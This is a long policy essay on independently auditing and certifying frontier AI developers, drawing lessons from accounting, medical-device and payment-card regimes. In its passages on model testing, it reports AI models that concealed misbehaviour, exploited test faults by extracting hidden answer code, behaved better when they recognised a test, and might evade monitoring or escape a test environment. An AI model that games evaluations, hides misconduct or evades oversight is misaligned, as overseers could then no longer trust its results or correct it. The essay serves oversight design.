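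The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of each firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and review the working papers rather than auditing the company again. If the auditors accepted a retailer's claim that its warehouses held $80 million of inventory, the inspectors would ask how the auditors knew the inventory was there.

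The most serious finding inspectors can make is that a firm signed its audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. They made this finding in 40 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024.

An auditor can approve correct accounts without checking them properly, so these figures don't mean that 39 per cent of company accounts are wrong. The sample also overstates the average rate, because inspectors pick audits that are more likely to have problems. But these auditors are licensed and experienced, and they know that an inspector may come. AI assessors will have newer methods and vaguer standards, so a supervisor should expect unsupported opinions to be at least as common among them.

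Audit firms can also try to cheat the inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

An AI supervisor could avoid this problem by inspecting every assessment, which would make a leaked list worthless. This would be feasible if developers release 15 major models a year. The supervisor would still need to keep secret which tests a second team would repeat.

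Inspections do little good unless the supervisor can remove bad firms. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, from auditing public companies after finding that it had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and presented them as new work. The failures affected more than 1,500 filings. Hundreds of companies needed a new auditor, and they could find one because many other firms do this work. If AI companies had only a few assessors to choose from, the supervisor would also need smaller penalties, such as barring an assessor from taking new clients or suspending the individuals responsible.

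### Spotting copied reports

The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work. Instead, another accounting firm reviews a sample of each SOC 2 auditor's work about once every three years. The auditor usually chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company paying its own auditor.

Such a review might easily have missed the nearly identical reports that former customers accuse Delve of fabricating. A reviewer who read only one could have found it reasonable, because the pattern is visible only across many reports. Delve denies the claims and says independent auditors were responsible for the opinions. Even if they were, a supervisor would still need to know whether those auditors did any work before they signed.

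The CMMC programme makes assessments easier to compare, because assessment firms must upload their data and results to a Defense Department system. An AI supervisor could require the same and use software to look for repeated passages, identical test results, or conclusions dated before the tests. A central archive of security reports would attract spies, so the supervisor should store the developers' most sensitive details separately or leave them on the developers' premises for inspectors to read.

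### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

In the European Union, many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a national government has approved and reported to the European Commission. The manufacturer pays for the assessment and can choose a notified body from any member country.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. During that period, TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company bought too little medical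 silicone for the number of implants it sold.

French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them. TÜV Rheinland said that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants, and that PIP had deceived it.

Courts disagreed about whether it owed the women anything. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued for €40,000. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left compensation to national law.

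Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020 the same court held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

Government approval did not prevent any of this. TÜV Rheinland had that approval, and the rules let it rely on announced visits. The EU has since required notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years, which is still infrequent. An AI law should explicitly require assessors to investigate any signs of deception they see and to compare a developer's account with records that are hard to fake. A cloud provider's bills, for example, could reveal that the developer had trained a model it never mentioned.

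The EU also made notified bodies apply for approval again under stricter rules. When those rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had been approved for medical devices. Manufacturers faced long queues, and the EU later postponed some deadlines until 2028. Like the Pentagon, the EU had raised its requirements before there were enough assessors to check compliance.

### California's two laws

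In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state recognise particularly capable ones, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. The state's Government Operations Agency administers both.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor can become | A designated independent verification organisation (IVO) | A registered AI auditor |
| Who needs this status | Nobody, because designation is voluntary | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts audits of the controls needed to comply with state law |
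| What the state checks | Expertise, methods and independence | Applicants supply information, but the law sets no entry test |
| Main deadline | The agency must write its criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | The registry must exist, and the ban on unregistered audits begins, on 1 January 2029 |
| Loss of status | Suspension or termination | Removal from the registry and possible referral to the Attorney General |

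*SB 813*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires an applicant to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses.

An IVO may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, though the developer can still hire a different IVO next year.

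The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. They have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

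These are sensible grounds, but someone has to discover the misconduct. SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect an IVO's audits or repeat any of its tests. Each IVO must report once a year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but that report could be accurate even if one of the IVO's audits was misleading.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but a court may consider an audit performed to a recognised standard as evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the agency instead identifies existing standards and convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers would benefit from weak criteria, so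 the agency will need enough expertise of its own to overrule them.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules for auditors' conduct. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars registered auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they designed or operated for the client. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client during an audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

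An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after an audit. In the final version, an individual auditor may apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of being hired could still influence the findings.

The audit report must cover the scope, the results, any deficiencies and possible remedies, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. It must also list what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. This last requirement is particularly useful for AI. If a developer let the assessor examine a model only with all its safeguards on, the assessor would have to report that it never saw what the model could do without them.

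The auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct the work long after a model's release. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so outsiders may never see the gaps it describes.

Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. Before removing an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, so most useful reports will have to come from the auditor's own staff. The law forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations, which may be its most important protection.

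The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules and most of its rules about reports. If the agency finds a violation, the state's accountancy board investigates them. Large accounting firms have long experience of managing conflicts of interest, but an accounting licence does not show that its holder can test a language model. The agency can adopt further regulations, which could require evidence of technical skill.

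The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two laws as working in tandem and as a framework in which auditors can begin to operate. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the bills. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open, so Illinois developers will have to choose their first auditors without it.

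### Slower routes in Virginia and Britain

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let private verifiers apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a licensing system would be feasible.

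The commission must consider the risks of AI in Virginia, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and what a system would cost. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The study's budget is $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That would pay for about nine days of a good AI engineer's time at Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year, so the commission will have to rely heavily on what others tell it.

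The UK government counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, employing an estimated 12,500 people, but independent assessors are a small part of that market. The government's roadmap compares three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms.

The government chose to start with the professionals. It thinks the market is too immature for the other two because few technical standards exist, and certifying a method too early could imply that experts agree on it when they do not yet. UKAS is nevertheless running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, particularly for highly capable AI.

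A consortium launched in 2026 is developing a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and an overview of the information they need from developers. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation (BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). A year after the roadmap, work on the code and the skills list was still under way (techUK's *One year on*).

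Starting with individual assessors makes sense where no one agrees on how to test a system, since a skilled assessor can adapt when a method stops working. But a voluntary code won't protect an assessor whose employer wants to keep a client. Compulsory registration would help more, because an assessor who signed off on tests nobody ran could be barred from practising at any firm.

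## Carrying out an assessment: access, evidence and verdict

Larkspur is an invented frontier developer that wants a certificate before it releases its next model. It has 900 employees and stores its models' weights in two data centres, one of which belongs to a cloud provider. The certification body has assigned an approved assessor and allowed 14 weeks for the assessment. All figures about Larkspur are illustrative.

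### Agreeing on the scope

The certification body sets the scope. The assessor has to find out whether Larkspur protects its unreleased weights, whether it followed its own frontier AI framework when it began using the new model internally, and how good the model is at cyberattacks.

Larkspur and the assessor then settle the practical terms in writing. Larkspur must answer every request for information within three working days. It may refuse a request, but the final report will list each refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise Larkspur could turn down the most awkward requests without readers finding out.

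The terms also have to allow for unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to choose their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge. For example, if an engineer mentions a third data centre in week five, the assessor should be able to visit it in week six.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the assessor can find out | What the assessor could miss |
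|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What Larkspur promised and which results it published | Whether the tests took place as described |
| Queries to a released model | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What the model could do without its filters, and what it did before release |
| Internal models, including versions without safeguards | What the model is capable of, and how it reasons while it works | Who can copy the weights, and how staff respond to warnings |
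| Staff and records | Whether Larkspur followed its procedures and what happened in past incidents | Anything that staff hide and no record contains |

Most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under the European Union's code of practice, however, developers whose models could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, Fortune (2026) reports.

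METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to internal versions. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. It also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model concealed misbehaviour.

METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches obvious deception would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But if the next model misbehaves less, it might be safer or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot show which is true without deep access to the company's internal systems.

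Testing only the finished model can also be too late, because a model can do harm inside the company months before any customer uses it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

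Deep access makes the assessor a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Larkspur's assessor therefore works in Larkspur's offices, on Larkspur's laptops, and takes no weights or code away. Larkspur could watch which files the assessor opens and prepare its explanations in advance. To make this harder, the assessor keeps its notes elsewhere and opens more files than it needs.

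### AVERI's assurance levels

Readers of a certificate need to know how much the assessor had to take on trust. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, to promote frontier AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published alongside the launch, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

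At AAL-1, the assessor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the assessor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company.

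The assessor would take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the developer. The Decoder reports that AAL-4 would be "treaty-grade", which suggests that rival governments could rely on it. Neither level is feasible yet.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the scale mostly restricts what an auditor may claim. Larkspur's assessment aims for AAL-2. At that level, a determined developer could still fool a competent assessor, for instance by training a model on rented computers that are missing from the records the assessor sees. The certificate should therefore state the level next to the verdict.

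### Interviews, records and samples

In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents are often the most trustworthy because their writers did not expect an outsider to read them, whereas managers and lawyers may have edited the written answers.

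Larkspur's assessor interviews 20 people without their managers or the company's lawyers present. It picks half of them at random from everyone who has access to the model weights, so that Larkspur can't offer only its most loyal staff. It asks several people the same question, such as what happened in March when a hacking test gave a result above the framework's threshold. One engineer recalls that the team reran the test with a weaker setup until the result fell below the threshold. The assessor can't fail Larkspur on one person's memory, but it can check the test logs to find out whether the reruns took place.

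Staff are less reliable when they estimate quantities. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

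The assessor next reads all 23 of Larkspur's decisions to release a model or waive a safety requirement, because there are few of them and any one could be disastrous. Managers have also approved 400 requests for access to the weights, and the assessor checks a random sample of 60. If 20 of the 400 approvals broke the rules, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the sample would include none of them. If just one did, there is an 85 per cent chance that the sample would miss it. If the assessor finds no violations in the sample, it can therefore conclude that they are rare, but not that there are none.

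Larkspur could also have left some cases off the list of approvals. To check, the assessor uses the storage system's records to pick 30 accounts that opened the weights, then looks for the approval for each one.

### Three possible verdicts on weight security

The weight-security criterion allows a thief with one researcher's account to take at most a tenth of a usable copy. Larkspur's smallest usable copy is 1,000 gigabytes, so the limit is 100 gigabytes. Larkspur says that its network lets out 2 megabytes per second and its security team stops any theft within 10 hours. The assessor measures both figures itself. It runs 30 exercises at times the security team does not know in advance, including nights and holidays.

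The work could end in any of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The inventory lists every copy and every account has an explanation. Six months of records are complete. The most a thief could take is 72 gigabytes, and the security team stops every exercise in time. | Larkspur gets a certificate for weight security. |
| Qualified pass | Everything is the same, except that Larkspur lost 19 days of alarm records while moving them to a new storage system. | The certificate names the missing days. It lapses if the next three months of records are incomplete. |
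| Fail | The speed limit applies to each machine, and one researcher can use five machines at once. A thief could take 360 gigabytes, and testers exceed 100 gigabytes in four exercises. | Larkspur gets no certificate until it fixes the limit and passes 30 new exercises. |

The qualified pass is the easiest verdict to abuse, because an assessor who wants to please Larkspur could use it to disguise a fail. Assessors should give it only if the missing evidence concerns a small, clearly described part of the work and everything else meets the criterion. The four failed exercises could never justify a qualified pass, even if Larkspur promised to fix the problem within a week.

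If the cloud provider refused to let the assessor into its data centre, half of Larkspur's copies of the weights would go unexamined. That gap would be too large for a qualified pass, but the assessor would not have shown that the weights were unsafe. The assessor should therefore decline to give an opinion, and Larkspur would get no certificate.

### Why a model is harder to test than a network

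A model's results depend partly on the tools and instructions it receives, whereas a speed limit on a network is the same whoever measures it. Suppose Larkspur reports that its model completes 12 of 100 hacking tasks, but the assessor gives it better tools and more attempts, and it completes 31. If the standard's limit is 25, the model passes on Larkspur's test and fails on the assessor's. The certification body should count the best result a realistic attacker could achieve, because attackers choose their own tools.

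The assessor also has to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 per cent confidence interval |
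|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. A certification standard with a limit of 100 hours would need a rule about cheating before the tests began. Otherwise, the assessor and the developer could each pick the number they preferred.

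Tests also go out of date quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take a human programmer three hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, METR's estimate was 12 hours, according to Understanding AI. An assessor might learn little about the second model from tasks that were difficult for the first. If Larkspur had seen the tasks before, it could also have trained its model on them, so the assessor should keep some new tasks private for each assessment.

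A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. The assessor can look for such reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything down. The assessor can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday use inside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. An assessor who repeated only the original tests would also have missed these failures.

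Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing her own views, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

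Her objection applies much more to deception than to weight security, where an assessor can count copies of the weights and measure response times. The certification body could give verdicts where it has a workable pass mark and publish only its findings elsewhere. For loss of control, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests examining a developer's internal incidents, whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems, and whether its AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

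### Disputes and the written opinion

Larkspur reads a draft in week 12 and points out that the assessor counted one data centre twice. The assessor corrects the error. Larkspur also objects that no real attacker would have the assessor's hacking tools. That is a matter of judgement, so the assessor replies in writing, and a panel that Larkspur did not choose decides whether the result stands. The report includes both arguments. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

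The opinion has to state the criteria, the level of assurance, the evidence and any gaps. Illinois law will prescribe some of what audits there must contain. The opinion should also separate whether a developer's claim is true from whether the developer has supported it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. A certification body should refuse a certificate in such a case even if it suspects that the claim is true.

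### METR inside Anthropic

When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Anthropic gave up this veto in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a six-person METR team had started to receive employee-like access, close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and more limited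 rights to publish.

METR's first major report under close access, published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build a better one, a company's capabilities could grow faster than its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, who held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

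METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
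| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion either. If a certification standard had set a limit of 1.5 times, METR's overall judgement would have exceeded it but some of the calculations would not, so certification would have depended on the choice of method.

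The assessment's clearest result was that Anthropic's public risk report was more certain than the private version. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

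METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in its amended stock market filing of November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the decision. Assessors need the private documents because nobody could have found this discrepancy in the public report.

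Readers still have to trust METR on much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

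Anthropic redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the danger METR was studying, but withholding it also protects Anthropic's business. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A supervising agency with the right to read the unredacted report could judge whether each redaction was necessary without revealing anything to competitors.

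### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI described outside assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went much further in September 2026, pledging to give outsiders employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

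Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for this during training, in tests and in everyday use inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Its staff will work on site, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

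| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Power over publication | No veto, but the company can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays |

AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

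A narrow scope can be useful, because a team that spends six weeks on one set of tests may find faults that a general review would miss. But an assessor with a fixed scope is less likely to find a problem nobody asked about. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which questions it could not investigate.

The agreements followed a dispute about what staff may tell outsiders. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not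 about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right, but an employee who hears about the dismissals may still hesitate before answering an assessor's questions. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. Larkspur's agreement names the channels staff may use, permits them to discuss anything within the scope, and forbids Larkspur from punishing anyone for an honest answer. An employee who is unsure whether a document is too sensitive to share can ask the certification body,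 which does not report the question to Larkspur.

### Publication, expiry and reassessment

Larkspur's assessor writes a full report for Larkspur's board, the certification body and the supervising agency, and a separate version for the public. Larkspur may ask for redactions in the public version, but the certification body decides whether to allow them. The public version states what kind of evidence is missing and whether the verdict depends on it. The certification body must decide on redactions within ten days, so that Larkspur can't use its requests to delay publication until after the model's release.

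Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its underlying assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They would combine periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

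Larkspur's certificate accordingly has separate dates for its parts. The findings on how it makes decisions last a year. The verdict on weight security lasts six months, and the results of the hacking tests last three. Some events end a verdict early:

| Event | Verdict that ends | What the assessor does again |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur retrains the model or gives it powerful new tools | Hacking ability | All the hacking tests |
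| Larkspur moves weights to a new data centre | Weight security | The inventory, access checks and exercises for that site |
| Somebody publishes a much better hacking tool for AI models | Hacking ability | A sample of tests with the new tool, then all of them if the results rise |
| A model escapes its test environment | Every verdict that the escape calls into question | An investigation of the cause, followed by the relevant tests |

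Larkspur must report the first two events before they happen, and an escape within 24 hours. The certification body can't rely on these reports alone, so it also receives automatic notices from Larkspur's storage system and its cloud provider whenever someone copies the weights to a new location. If Larkspur moves the weights without reporting it first, the public register shows the weight-security verdict as suspended the same day.

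## Making certificates matter without a legal mandate

If Larkspur lost its certificate and no law required one, it could still release its model the same day. The certificate would matter only if customers, suppliers, insurers or courts treated Larkspur worse without it.

The value of a certificate limits how strict a voluntary standard can be. Suppose a certificate brings a developer $20 million a year in extra sales and cheaper insurance. If meeting the standard costs $50 million a year, the developer will probably forgo certification, and the certification body will have to relax the standard or lose the client. A strict private scheme therefore needs to control something that companies can't do without, as card companies and browser makers do.

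### Payment cards

Stolen card numbers cost the card industry money. According to Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines*, this gave Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands a direct financial motive to fight data theft. They wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which requires merchants to encrypt card numbers, limit which staff can see them and test their networks regularly.

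The card brands also created the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard and trains assessors but can't punish anyone. Each brand decides who must prove compliance and how, as the council's *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013) explains.

Enforcement works through a chain of contracts. Visa requires the bank that handles a supermarket's card payments (the acquiring bank) to make its merchants follow the standard, and the bank writes that duty into its contract with the supermarket. The largest merchants are assessed every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

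According to O'Reilly's *Compliance and Compliance Programmes*, a merchant that fails may have to pay higher processing fees and monthly penalties until it fixes the problem, and further fines if there is a breach. In the worst case, it can no longer accept cards, which few shops would survive.

Cardholders lose little in a breach, because Visa bars issuing banks from holding cardholders liable for fraud they report in time (CU Times, *Data breach*, 2018). The banks refund the stolen money and replace the cards, then recover part of the cost through the card network's contracts.

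That part can be small. In late 2012 a breach at Schnucks, an American supermarket chain, exposed about 2.4 million cards. The card networks charged Schnucks just over $1.5 million, which it later split with its card processor and acquiring bank (JD Supra). The total charge was about 63 cents per card. Four issuing banks sued Schnucks for more, estimating the losses in the tens of millions of dollars (National Law Review). In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims, reasoning that the banks had joined the payment system voluntarily and could not sue just because its reimbursements disappointed them (Alston & Bird, 2018).

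A certificate does not protect the merchant from these charges. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it. Target later agreed to pay card issuers more than $100 million. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Investigators who know how the thieves got in can nearly always find a broken rule, so a finding of noncompliance is little evidence of how careful a merchant was. But the risk of being charged despite a certificate gives merchants a reason to keep working on security after the assessor leaves.

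The card brands wrote this standard to reduce their own industry's losses. It protects card numbers much better than it protects a shopper's address or medical purchases. If an AI company's suppliers enforced a safety standard by contract, they would probably also concentrate on harms they might have to pay for. They would bear only a fraction of the total cost of a pandemic started with a model's help.

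### Web browsers

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to confirm that the site is genuine. It relies on a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls a web address and then signs a digital certificate for it. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of authorities that their software trusts. Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so a single careless one puts the users of every site at risk. To stay on the list, an authority must pass an audit every year, usually by a firm that it chooses and pays.

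DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits when an attacker broke into its systems in the summer of 2011. The attacker issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites, which someone used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. An Iranian Gmail user raised the alarm in late August after his browser displayed a warning. Investigators later found that important servers had no antivirus software and a weak administrator password. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

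Symantec was much larger. It had issued about 30 per cent of the web certificates that were valid in early 2015. Two years later, an independent researcher found certificates that Symantec and its partners had issued improperly. Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise the partners, and Symantec called the accusation exaggerated. Google removed Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, so that websites had time to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor.

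In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year. Entrust had repeatedly broken rules and failed to keep its promises to improve, though there was no known break-in. Certificates it had already issued continued to work until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business in early 2025.

Annual audits did not prevent any of these failures. The browser makers could act because they had other evidence, such as users' reports and public logs of certificates. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018, which lets any researcher look for mistakes. An AI certification body could similarly publish a register of incidents and suspended certificates, so outsiders can notice problems between assessments.

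Browser makers also risk little by removing an authority, because a website can replace its certificate within minutes, often for free. An authority that Chrome rejects has almost nothing left to sell. But browser makers are not neutral. Google launched its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it proposed sanctions against Symantec.

### Who could shut out an AI developer?

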